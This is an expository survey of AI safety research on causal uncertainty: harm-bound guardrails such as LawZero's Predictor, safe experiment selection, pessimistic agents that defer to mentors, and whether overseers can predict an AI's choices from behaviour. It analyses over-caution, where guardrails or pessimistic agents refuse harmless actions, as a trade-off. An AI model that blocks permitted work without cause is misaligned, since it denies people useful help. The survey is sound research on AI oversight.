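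A third reply comes from later work by some of the same researchers, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). They allow theories of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code, and argue that every known scientific model can be expressed this way. Allowing so many theories makes it more plausible that the true one has a positive prior. But that prior may be tiny, because it falls exponentially with the length of the theory's description. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior of about 10^−30. An α small enough to protect such a theory would also admit a vast number of false ones, some of which would predict disaster from almost any action.

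The paper lists this kind of over-caution as an open problem and suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a related idea, in which an agent with a very broad prior hands control to a trusted mentor when it is uncertain enough that acting seems risky.

### LawZero's Predictor

*Safety from Honesty* is part of a project at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal where Bengio is scientific director. The project aims to build an AI system that predicts without having goals of its own. At the system's core is the Predictor, a neural network trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements about the world, given a fixed dataset. The dataset separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the network learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the network for what happens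 after somebody uses its answers.

A separate guardrail decides whether to release each answer. It asks the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm H under two interventions, one that releases the answer and one that withholds it. It then compares the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the two probabilities:

excess = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld.

A negative excess counts as zero. If the excess reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. The same test can apply to an action, which the system replaces with some safe default if the excess reaches the threshold.

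Because the guardrail compares log-odds, it reacts to small risks that grow by a large factor. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 gives an excess of 2.3, the same as a rise from 0.1 to about 0.53. Because it compares the action with abstaining, it does not count dangers that exist anyway against the system. But this treats abstaining as the cautious choice. According to the paper, situations where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. The server case is one of these situations.

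The guardrail uses the posterior probability of harm, averaged over causal models. In the earlier example, suppose that withholding carries a risk of 0.001 under both the benign and dangerous theories. Acting has an excess of 7.3 under the dangerous theory, but its averaged risk is only 0.0016, an excess of 0.47. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would allow the action, while a credible set with a small enough α would block it.

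A prior that favours short descriptions makes this worse for hidden confounders, because a model with an extra hidden cause usually takes longer to describe. If the operators' signal adds 10 bits to the description, the hidden-signal model gets a weight of about 1 in 1,000. The averaged outage probability of a restart is then 0.0505, about half that of leaving the server alone, so the excess is zero and the restart goes ahead.

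The paper's main theorem does not rule out such a mistake, because it judges harm by the posterior and not by the truth. It defines a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer, as calculated from the exact posterior. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers:

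- the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with a similar training loss
- the largest factor by which training can increase that share

Bengio and colleagues argue that the first number is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm requires it to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They present this only as an illustration, since the theorem does not assume independence. They expect the second number to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences. Neither number can be calculated in practice, but a search that found many dangerous Predictors with a similar loss could disprove the claim about the first.

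The theorem therefore addresses the fear that a Predictor might deviate from the posterior in a harmful pattern. If the posterior itself gives the true model too little weight, a Predictor that matches it perfectly can approve a restart that fails half the time, and the theorem still holds. The paper states that its theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards, and it excludes honest mistakes due to a lack of data. It also notes that some causal models in its framework are impossible to distinguish, and gives the harmless example that a mass in kilograms might determine the mass in pounds, or the other way round. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

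Even with a perfect posterior, a limit on each release does not limit the total risk. If 100 releases each added 0.05 to the log-odds, and the additions accumulated, a risk of 0.001 would grow to about 0.13. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the whole sequence of releases stays within the limit. They suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases, but leave the details to future work.

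An overseer worried about hidden confounders could change the guardrail to calculate the excess separately for each model in a credible set and withhold the answer if any excess is above the threshold. In the two-theory example, this would raise the excess from 0.47 to 7.3. But it would also make the guardrail over-cautious again, as a small α does, and the Predictor would have to output what individual causal models imply as well as their average.

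## Learning more without causing the harm one fears

A trial would show how dangerous it is to restart the server, but only by restarting it. Suppose the owners can test one action at a time by applying it to every machine for a while. A single test could show which action is safer only if it tests restarting, the action they fear. A test of leaving servers alone would replace the range of possible outage rates for that action, 0.06 to 0.46, with a single number, but that number would still lie inside the range for restarting, 0.02 to 0.62. A test of restarting would settle the matter if either of the two named models is true, because one gives an outage rate of 0.05, which is below the lowest possible rate for leaving servers alone, and the other gives 0.50, which is above the highest.

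Restarting at random moments is an acceptable test if an outage is just a nuisance. Each restart that ends in an outage favours the hidden-signal model over the no-signal model by 10 to 1, and each uneventful one favours the no-signal model by 1.9 to 1, so a handful of restarts would usually be enough to distinguish the two. But if a failed restart permanently destroys data, even one failure may be unacceptable.

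*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in the long run must keep trying everything. Unless it can count on near-maximal reward forever, it eventually either causes each conceivable event, including its own destruction, or makes that event impossible. An agent that avoids whatever might be harmful escapes this danger but may never learn whether its caution was necessary.

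### A fault that no amount of experience reveals

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example of this ignorance. An agent plans with a learned world model, and its decisions turn out badly. The fault may lie in the model's predictions or in how the agent uses them, and the engineers want to know which to repair.

1. The agent chooses among actions A, B and C. Each leads to a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0.
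2. In reality, A always leads to the bad state and C always to the good one. B leads to the good state with probability q.
3. The world model predicts that all three lead to the bad state. The planner compares only A and B, and chooses A if they tie.
4. The agent therefore always chooses A and always gets 0, exactly as its model predicts.

With a correct world model, the planner would choose B and get q on average. The world model's error therefore accounts for a loss of q, and the planner's failure to consider C accounts for the remaining 1 − q. But the agent never tries B, so its records are the same for every q from 0 to 1. Any estimate of the planner's share is off by at least one half, on average, for some value of q. Always answering "one half" does as well in the worst case as any method that uses the records.

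The world model makes no errors about anything the agent does, so checking its predictions against experience would not expose the problem. The problem also remains if the planner estimates each action's value from a limited number of simulated runs, as many real planners do. Repeated trials of B would reveal q, but if B could also cause a disaster, the records would not show that either.

Zhu and colleagues propose a rule, verify-then-promote, that compares a new behaviour with a reference behaviour. Let S be the new behaviour's predicted advantage, B a bound on the world model's error in predicting that advantage, and ξ a margin for estimation error.

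- If S is greater than B + ξ, adopt the new behaviour.
- If S is greater than ξ but not B + ξ, keep the reference and gather evidence about this comparison.
- If S is no greater than ξ, keep the reference.

Based on the logged rates, restarting the server would prevent 5 outages per 100 cases, but under the natural bounds it might cause 56 more, so the prediction could be wrong by 61. The agent would therefore keep leaving the server alone and look for evidence. Detecting an advantage half as large takes about four times as many trials.

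In simulated environments, Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of cases that shared a world model and a record of past behaviour but differed in one untried action. The method attributed the failure correctly 50.25 per cent of the time without targeted evidence, which is about chance, and 100 per cent of the time with it. They also tested the rule on language models that call software tools, using a second model to predict the results of possible revisions. On one benchmark, a small model completed 69 per cent of tasks unaided, 22.5 per cent when it accepted every proposed revision, and 78 per cent with the rule.

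These results show the value of checking predictions before relying on them, but checking can still be dangerous under this rule. The error bound comes either from earlier cases where someone measured the true error or from direct trials of each action in each state. Neither source is available for an action that nobody dares to try.

### Choosing an experiment before seeing its result

A less dangerous experiment may still narrow the harm range. In *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, Maringgele and Etesami (2026) show how to compare experiments before running them. For each result that the existing data allow, they calculate how wide the range would be after that result. An experiment's "epistemic potency" is the current width minus the largest of these widths, so the experiment is guaranteed to narrow the range by at least that much.

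For the server, the relevant range is for the difference in outage probability between the two actions, which has a width of 1.

| Trial | Remaining width | Potency | Possible outage rate during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave every server alone | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
| Restart every server | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.02 to 0.62 |
| Toss a coin for each server | 0 | 1 | 0.04 to 0.54 |

The potency of testing a single action here equals the share of logged cases in which the operators did something else. A trial would therefore reveal the most about the actions they took least often, but they may have avoided those actions for a good reason.

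Maringgele and Etesami give every experiment a cost and look for the set of experiments with the highest potency within a budget. The method allows costs other than money, so an overseer could set each experiment's cost to the greatest harm it could cause while running, and make the cost infinite for any experiment that risks irreversible harm.

Many candidate experiments are useless, and two checks on the causal graph can identify some of them without calculating any ranges. One rules out experiments whose results the existing data already determine. The other rules out experiments in which the hidden causes relevant to the question can affect the measured outcome only through variables the experimenter sets. Together, the checks eliminated 74 per cent of candidates on average in randomly generated graphs and 63 per cent in 11 standard test networks.

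Maringgele and Etesami then applied the method to American health survey data on 5,833 people to estimate how much physical activity changes the chance of not having diabetes. Under their assumed graph, the effect could be anywhere from −0.445 to 0.419, a width of 0.864. The costs below are in illustrative units.

| Evidence | Cost | Potency |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in whom activity would cause diabetes | 1 | 0.44 |
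| Trial in which people are inactive | 2 | 0.36 |
| Trial in which people are active | 2 | 0.50 |
| Share harmed, plus the active trial | 3 | 0.50 |
| Share harmed, plus the inactive trial | 3 | 0.78 |

The active trial is better on its own, but the inactive trial is much better when combined with the share harmed. Choosing experiments by how well each does alone would therefore waste part of the budget.

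The lowest-cost entry in the table is a rate of counterfactual harm, which a trial generally cannot identify. The method allows it because it treats a defensible assumption in the same way as an experimental result. If activity never causes diabetes, the effect lies between 0.074 and 0.419, so activity helps. That conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption that activity never causes diabetes.

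Judging experiments by their worst result can also be too strict. In the earlier example, random prompts to the server's operators narrowed the range for the difference from 1 to 0.70 when the hidden-signal model was true. Yet those prompts have zero potency, because the operators might ignore them, leaving the range unchanged. An overseer who used only this criterion would reject a fairly gentle experiment that could have revealed a serious risk. Maringgele and Etesami acknowledge that other criteria may select different experiments. Their method also assumes a known graph and an exactly known data distribution.

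### Asking a language model which way the arrow points

Some knowledge about causes is available without new experiments. A person who reads the variable names "altitude" and "temperature" knows that altitude influences temperature, even if they might not be able to tell from the numbers alone. Large language models have learned much of this knowledge from text. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (Mohsin, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this knowledge can be trusted when it comes from a model.

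Researchers simulated data from five standard causal networks with between 8 and 37 variables, and ran algorithms that recover as much of the graph as the data allow. For each arrow whose direction the algorithms could not determine, they asked the language model Claude Opus 4.5 ten times which variable was the cause. They accepted an answer if at least six responses agreed and the resulting graph was still consistent.

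The main score is directed F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the graph contains wrong arrows or misses true ones. The language model's answers raised it by 0.186. Choosing directions at random raised it by 0.104, because an undirected link earns no credit and so any guess tends to help. The language model's knowledge accounts for the remaining 0.083, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.019 to 0.146.

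The variable descriptions mattered. The model gave the right direction in 89 per cent of requests when the variables had their correct descriptions, and in 55 per cent when the researchers shuffled the descriptions among them. But these networks are widely published, so the model may have partly memorized them, and it might do worse on a system that nobody has written about.

Improving the graph on average is not enough for safety, because one wrong arrow from the language model can rule out the true graph. Mohsin and colleagues therefore keep every candidate graph that contradicts the language model on at most k arrows. When they started from candidates certain to include the true graph, requiring full agreement (k = 0) kept it only a third of the time. Allowing up to four contradictions (k = 4), a limit chosen from separate calibration cases, kept it every time.

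In practice, an algorithm learns the candidate graphs from finite data, and they often do not include the true graph. In 80 planned tests with learned candidates, the stored set contained the true graph only 3 times. Pooling graphs learned from resampled data raised this to 6 times but increased the average set from about 45 graphs to about 4,300. If the true graph is not in the set, no method of using the language model's advice can recover it.

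### Why the bound covers acting and harming together

Mohsin and colleagues also analyse an agent that acts only if every retained graph predicts a benefit. Let p be the probability that the original candidates include the true graph, and δ the allowed probability that screening discards it. They prove that

P(the agent acts and the action does not help) ≤ 1 − p + δ.

If the true graph is still in the set, it is one of the graphs that predict a benefit, so any action the agent takes will help. The agent can take an action that doesn't help only when the true graph is missing from the set, which happens with probability at most 1 − p + δ.

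The result limits failures as a share of all cases, not as a share of the agent's actions. Suppose p = 0.97 and δ = 0.03, so that the bound is 6 per cent of all cases. If the agent acts in 60 per cent of cases, up to a tenth of its actions may fail to help. If it acts in only 6 per cent of cases, all of its actions may fail. Bounding the probability of harm given action requires dividing by the probability of acting, and the theorem sets no minimum for that probability.

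This could happen in practice because the graphs in a set may be most likely to agree when the true graph is missing. Suppose the true graph predicts harm. The agent won't act while that graph is in the set. If someone removes it by mistake, the remaining graphs may all predict a benefit, and the agent will act. If an agent rarely acts, most of its actions could therefore follow the mistaken removal of the true graph. The guarantee for verify-then-promote has the same joint form.

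For the learned graphs, p was so low that the bound was above 1 and guaranteed nothing. In practice, the agent acted in 80 per cent of evaluations and caused harm in only 1.3 per cent, or about 1 action in 60. A wrong graph can still predict correctly whether an action helps. But the reported ranges contained the true effect only 60 per cent of the time, so these results are a weak basis for trusting the agent in a new setting.

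The bound assumes that the agent knows what each graph implies about the benefit, and errors in those estimates add to the bound. The study also assumes no hidden confounders. A language model could confirm that restarts influence outages rather than the reverse, but this direction is the same in the no-signal and hidden-signal models, so confirming it would not distinguish them.

### A pessimist with a mentor

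An agent can learn by asking someone who knows how to act, rather than by experimenting. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent has a prior over world models and another over ways the mentor might behave, and updates both over time.

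At each step, the agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then finds the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. To decide whether to ask for help, it draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

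Cohen and Hutter prove three things about this agent:

- In the long run, its own policy earns at least as much as the mentor's.
- The probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.
- If β is close enough to 1, it will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before.

The last result covers disasters that the designers never thought to describe. Its proof uses the fact that data cannot distinguish certain models, which was a weakness in the methods of earlier sections.

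1. Take an event E that has never happened. Consider a twin of the true world model that makes identical predictions until E occurs, after which all rewards are zero for ever.
2. As long as E has not occurred, the data cannot favour either model. The twin's posterior probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's.
3. The true model's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior w, for the same reason as in the credible-set guarantee. The twin's posterior therefore also stays above some minimum, and a large enough β keeps the twin in the set.
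4. Any plan that would immediately cause E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses a plan with a positive worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise asks the mentor.

The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the true model's starting probability. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, an agent that is "95 per cent pessimistic" (β = 0.95) gets a bound of 5,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 5 per cent requires a β of 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by letting the mentor act alone for a while first. If that raised w to 0.5, a β of 0.99975 would give the same 5 per cent bound.

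The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. But the precedent rule applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent will still be over-cautious and avoid harmless novelties.

### What the mentor has to be like

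The guarantees assume realizability for both the world models and the mentor models. They also assume that the mentor's choices depend only on the recorded history and chance. The server's operators violate this assumption if they use an unrecorded signal. The agent would then expect its own restarts to be as safe as theirs, because in its world models the result of an action does not depend on who chose it. This is the self-delusion described earlier, and pessimism about the listed models does not prevent it.

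A designer could record "restart by an operator" and "restart by the agent" as different actions. Operators' successful restarts would then no longer automatically count as evidence about the agent's restarts. But operators could not demonstrate the agent's version, so the agent might always have to ask.

The precedent theorem would not protect the server in any case, because it limits only the first occurrence of an event, and outages after restarts are already in the logs. It also doesn't cover disasters that the mentor causes. The agent can be computed only with very simple sets of models, and the results about its performance hold in the limit, so they don't show how long it will need help.

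Later work shows that some assumption about the mentor is unavoidable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent whose payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe then. Its overall success is the product of these chances, so later good behaviour cannot make up for a fatal mistake. They prove that, in general, an algorithm either constantly asks the mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

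The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are not fatal. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which the rate at which the agent asks questions and its total shortfall relative to the mentor both fall toward zero as the time horizon grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that the total shortfall has to vanish, not just the average per step, because small losses at each step can add up to ruin when damage is permanent.

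In the server example, an operator who restarts machines by feel may be an excellent mentor to consult, but the AI system may learn poorly from the operator's decisions because the signal behind them isn't recorded. The owners may therefore have to keep paying for the operator's time, or find that signal and record it.

### Can a system learn causes without acting?

Some critics think that learning only from a fixed dataset handicaps an AI system such as the Predictor of Bengio and colleagues. They argue that many causal models fit the same correlations, so a system that only observes cannot learn what causes what, however much data it receives. In their view, systems that act on the world can learn this and will therefore become better scientists than the safe system.

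The two server models show that the premise about correlations is correct. Research on learning agents also supports the view that acting makes causes easier to learn. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes learning causes from passive data as much harder than intervening and observing the result. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) predicts that large pretrained models will speed up causal discovery, but argues that identifying causes will still depend on assumptions, prior knowledge and interventions.

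The system can learn about interventions without intervening itself, because its data can contain records of other people's experiments. If a report states that researchers assigned a drug by coin toss and describes what happened, a reader can learn the drug's average effect without treating anyone. *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents* (2020) notes that humans learn causes by watching others as well as by acting, and argues that learning from others requires understanding their actions as interventions.

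Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether records of experiments can teach a system how to experiment. They trained an agent to imitate an expert that acted on artificial systems of five variables. The expert first changed each variable to see what it influenced, then used what it had learned to maximise a chosen variable. The variable D never influenced the variable E in the training systems but strongly influenced it in the test systems, so the agent had to discover this link for itself. The agent earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than simple rules based on correlations did.

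This result answers only part of the objection. The agent had learned a method from passive data, but it still had to experiment in each new system. The expert's records were also unusually informative, because the expert changed every variable to find out its effect. The server's logs also record actions, but not why the operators chose them. Records of other people's actions can replace an experiment only if they also include enough information about how those people chose.

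*A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery* describes a test for AI scientists and distinguishes retrieving known causes from discovering new ones. A passive system can do well at retrieval, which is enough to answer many practical questions about safety. But for a new chemical or a new kind of machine, there may be no past experiment to retrieve.

In those cases, a passive system can still keep the remaining models under consideration, without averaging them into the kind of compromise Flaxman and colleagues describe, and refuse an action if it would be disastrous under any plausible model. But its harm ranges would be wider than those of a system that had run the right experiments, so it would have to refuse more often.

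It could also recommend experiments for people to carry out. Bengio and colleagues leave any actions to separate software, whose steps the Predictor checks for harm, but they also require that the Predictor's deployed outputs not feed back into its training. If the Predictor recommended experiments and later trained on the results, its answers would influence its future training data. That influence would be weaker if people chose the experiments, or if a fixed procedure did, such as the one that ranks them by potency. Even then, a person would have to decide whether the knowledge is worth the risk of restarting the server.

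## Predicting an AI's choices when its own world model is unknown

The earlier sections covered the effects of an action. An overseer who lets an AI system choose for itself also needs to know which action it will take. That depends on the system's own causal model, and several different models may fit the behavior the overseer has observed.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how well an overseer can predict an AI in an environment where nobody has yet seen it act. They assume the AI takes the action with the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model. The model need not be a separate component, as long as the AI behaves as if it used such a model. They use "belief" to mean any probability that follows from the model.

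### What the overseer knows

The overseer records the AI's inputs, its actions and the resulting utility, scored from 0 to 1. The overseer can learn from these records what each action does in the training environment, if the AI has sometimes tried every action and the records include everything the AI reacts to. If the AI could see the server's signal but the records omitted it, the overseer would face the same confounding as before.

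The main assumption, called grounding, is that for every action, the AI's internal model gives the correct distribution of the recorded variables in the training environment. This is plausible for an AI that learned there by trial and error. Grounding makes the AI's choices in that environment predictable, but it does not determine what the internal model implies once the environment changes. The overseer therefore has to consider every internal model that fits the training environment.

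The preference gap between two actions is the difference in their expected utility in the new environment, according to the AI's model. Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability:

- An AI is weakly predictable if the overseer can exclude at least one action, because it is not the best in any compatible internal model.
- An AI is strongly predictable if the same action is the best in every compatible internal model.

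With only two actions, these amount to the same thing.

### A medical AI and a second drug

In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart directly.

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | no | yes |
| 2 | low | no | yes |
| 3 | low | yes | no |
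| 4 | high | yes | yes |
| 5 | low | no | no |

Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 cures 40 per cent, so a grounded AI chooses treatment 1. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure at the high level. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that both reproduce the table but make different predictions for these patients.

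| Setting | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.4 | 0.6 | treatment 1 |
| Second drug, model A | 0.2 | 0.8 | treatment 1 |
| Second drug, model B | 0.8 | 0.4 | treatment 0 |

To find the full range, split the patients by their blood pressure in training.

1. The second drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent who already had high blood pressure. Treatment 1 cures all of them, and treatment 0 cures half.
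2. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond when their blood pressure is high. The AI's model could predict that a treatment cures all of them or none.
3. The AI could therefore expect a recovery rate of 0.4 to 1.0 with treatment 1, and 0.2 to 0.8 with treatment 0.
4. The preference gap in favour of treatment 1 lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The gap can have either sign, so the overseer cannot exclude either treatment.

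### When the overseer can exclude an action

Suppose that the new environment fixes a variable Z at the value z, and that each action either succeeds or fails. If the AI has no further information about the case, their first theorem implies that the overseer can exclude action b in favour of action a exactly when

P(Z = z, success | do(a)) + P(Z = z, failure | do(b)) > 1.

Suppose the actions do not affect Z, and let q be the share of training cases in which Z already had the value z. To predict that the AI will choose a over b, a's success rate among those cases must exceed b's by more than (1 − q)/q. This is impossible when q is one half or less, because two success rates cannot differ by more than 1. The second drug creates a condition that only 40 per cent of patients had in training, so no results from those patients could have made the AI predictable.

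The requirement is strict when actions differ only slightly. Suppose an agent has learned from trials that outages follow 5 per cent of restarts and 10 per cent of decisions to leave the server alone. The owners now plan to switch a cache on permanently. If the cache was on in 90 per cent of training cases, the overseer can be sure that the agent will still restart only if restarting has an advantage of more than 11 percentage points, and it has only 5. If the cache was on in 98 per cent of cases, an advantage of about 2 points is enough, so the agent will restart.

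Watching a grounded AI in more environments can only help the overseer predict its choices. When the planned change fixes several variables, the overseer may have seen the AI in environments where some of them were already fixed. Each environment gives its own limits on the value of each action, and the overseer can use the tightest limits for each action.

At the other extreme, the AI may learn that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the preference gap could then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the training data. For example, every patient may now have the blood pressure they did not have before. The data don't show how patients respond to treatment after that change, so the AI could expect each treatment to cure everyone or no one.

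Knowing how common each condition is in the new environment helps a little. If 90 per cent of the new patients have high blood pressure, the gap for those patients lies between about −0.56 and 1. Bellot and colleagues note that this bound may be wider than necessary, so the AI could be predictable even when the bound does not show it.

### What the AI believes about fairness and harm

An overseer may also want to know whether an AI believes that it treats people unfairly. Under the counterfactual definition that Bellot and colleagues use, an AI regards a decision as fair to members of a group if it expects that they would have had the same outcome in another group. If 70 per cent of the group do well under the decision, the difference the AI expects could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always has a width of 1 and includes zero. Behaviour alone can therefore never prove that an AI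 regards its decisions as unfair or as nearly fair.

A test for direct discrimination changes a person's group and holds everything else fixed. Behaviour narrows the range of possible values for direct discrimination, but that range always includes zero.

Beliefs about counterfactual harm are easier to limit. A grounded AI knows each action's success rate, so its belief lies in the range that a trial leaves open, which for the two outage rates above is 0 to 5 per cent of servers. (The formula printed in the paper's theorem on harm does not match its definition. It gives limits for the share of cases that turn out well under both actions.)

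### What competence reveals

An overseer can learn more about an AI's model by setting it many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states, all visible to it and all reachable from one another. The agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its choices then determine the probability P of every transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

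√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method gives the agent goals that can be met in either of two ways. For example, the agent might be asked to restart the server many times and have either at most k outages or more than k, with its first move committing it to one of the two. A competent agent tends to choose the likelier option, so the overseer can estimate the outage probability from the value of k at which the agent's choice switches. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.03 if the true probability is 0.05, and about 0.07 if it is 0.50, which is small enough to distinguish the no-signal model from the hidden-signal model. The overseer needs only the agent's first move and does not have to let it restart anything.

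This theorem assumes that the agent is competent, but not that it satisfies Savage's axioms of rationality. It also requires goals with several steps, because an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals reveals nothing definite about any transition. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption. The average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

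Real agents are usually good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any fixed performance standard, an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and goal will fall below it on some long enough goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using a trusted measurement of the transition's true probability and goals that depend only on that transition. In a maze, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the task involved a pen and paper on uncertified transitions.

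Outside the certified area, bad behaviour is hard to interpret because the agent may have a wrong model of the world or may plan badly with a good one. Lu and colleagues show that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour counts as competent.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the recovery result to agents that randomise and are competent only on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also covers agents that randomise and finds that they give a less accurate estimate. Hidden states are a more serious obstacle because, as Nayebi points out, different hidden dynamics can produce the same behaviour on every goal up to a given length.

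### What competence leaves open

Nayebi proves that even perfectly recovering what each action does would not, in general, determine counterfactuals. Even if an agent achieved every goal the overseer sets for the server, that would not make it any easier to infer what share of servers the agent believes a restart harms.

An AI's skill at many goals in one environment also doesn't show how it would respond to a change in that environment. Richens and colleagues note that if a state contains two variables, an agent can achieve every goal without knowing which of them influences the other. Similarly, the medical AI could perform equally well in the training hospital with model A or model B, because the two models agree completely about what the treatments do there.

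*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents whose utility the overseer knows. If such an agent chooses optimally under a wide enough range of interventions, its choices identify the causal graph and the joint distribution of everything that influences its utility.

The overseer could run such a test on the medical AI by telling it that a certain share of patients take the second drug and asking it to choose one treatment for all of them. Treatment 1 is ahead by 0.2 among patients who do not take the drug. Under model B, treatment 0 is ahead by 0.4 among those who do, so the AI switches to treatment 0 once their share exceeds one third. Under model A, the AI chooses treatment 1 whatever the share.

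The test works only if the AI's answers match what it would actually do. Bellot and colleagues doubt that an overseer can rely on a language model to describe its own future behaviour accurately. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) adds that recovery methods of this kind depend on telling the agent which task or environment it faces. If the agent has to work this out from experience, the information is in its memory instead.

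### Testing the assumptions

Grounding is unlikely to hold exactly. Bellot and colleagues repeat the medical example for an AI whose probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 for any event in training. They estimate the range of the preference gap by randomly sampling distributions within that error, and the range widens from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.55, 0.88]. The random samples did not reach the exact limits, which are −0.6 and 0.9.

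The AI may also fail to choose the best action when the difference is small. If it reliably rejects an action only when an alternative is better by more than some margin λ, the overseer can predict its choice only when the preference gap is sure to exceed λ. With the cache on in 98 per cent of training cases, the overseer can be sure only of a gap of at least 0.029 in favour of restarting, which is too small to predict a restart if λ is 0.05.

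A wrong assumption about the AI's utility does more damage. Suppose the medical AI has its own definition of recovery, which covers at least 90 per cent of the cases that the hospital counts as recoveries. The gap is then between −0.64 and 0.82. An assumption of this form can never exclude an action, even at 100 per cent, because the AI might also count any number of the hospital's failures as successes. The overseer would also have to limit how often the AI does this.

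The overseer also cannot easily infer the utility and the causal model together. If the AI gives treatment 0 to patients on the second drug, it may be using model B, or it may value something other than recovery. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that infers simulated agents' goals and beliefs from their movements. But the system's training data include the agents' true goals and beliefs, and the paper does not argue that behaviour alone would identify them.

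The predictions also require the AI's internal model to stay stable, apart from the change the AI knows about. An AI that keeps learning after deployment may soon have a different model. An AI that follows a rule against certain actions, whatever their expected utility, does not fit the framework. Bellot and colleagues also assume unlimited data and no feedback loops among the variables.

Further assumptions can make the AI more predictable. If its model contains no hidden common cause of blood pressure and recovery, it will expect patients on the second drug to respond like the high-pressure patients in training. It then expects treatment 1 to cure everyone and treatment 0 to cure half, so it chooses treatment 1. But to predict this choice, the overseer has to know that the AI makes this assumption, even if the assumption is true of the patients.

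### From possible actions to possible consequences

If the preference gap is known only to lie between −0.4 and 0.8, the AI could choose either treatment, so the overseer has to prepare for both. The range does not give the probability of each choice, so it does not imply that treatment 1 is twice as likely as treatment 0. Narrowing the range to between −0.01 and 0.8 would not change what the overseer has to prepare for, because the AI could still choose either treatment. In contrast, any reduction in the upper end of a harm range reduces the worst harm that the overseer has to plan for.

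To work out the possible consequences, the overseer needs a harm range for every action the AI might take. For patients on the second drug, treatment 1 could fail in 0 to 60 per cent of cases and treatment 0 in 20 to 80 per cent. The AI's model may be wrong about this drug, so the AI might choose treatment 0 when that treatment fails 80 per cent of the time. If the model were right, the AI would always choose the better treatment, and the failure rate could not exceed 60 per cent. The overseer can ensure the same limit without knowing anything about the AI's model by allowing only treatment 1.

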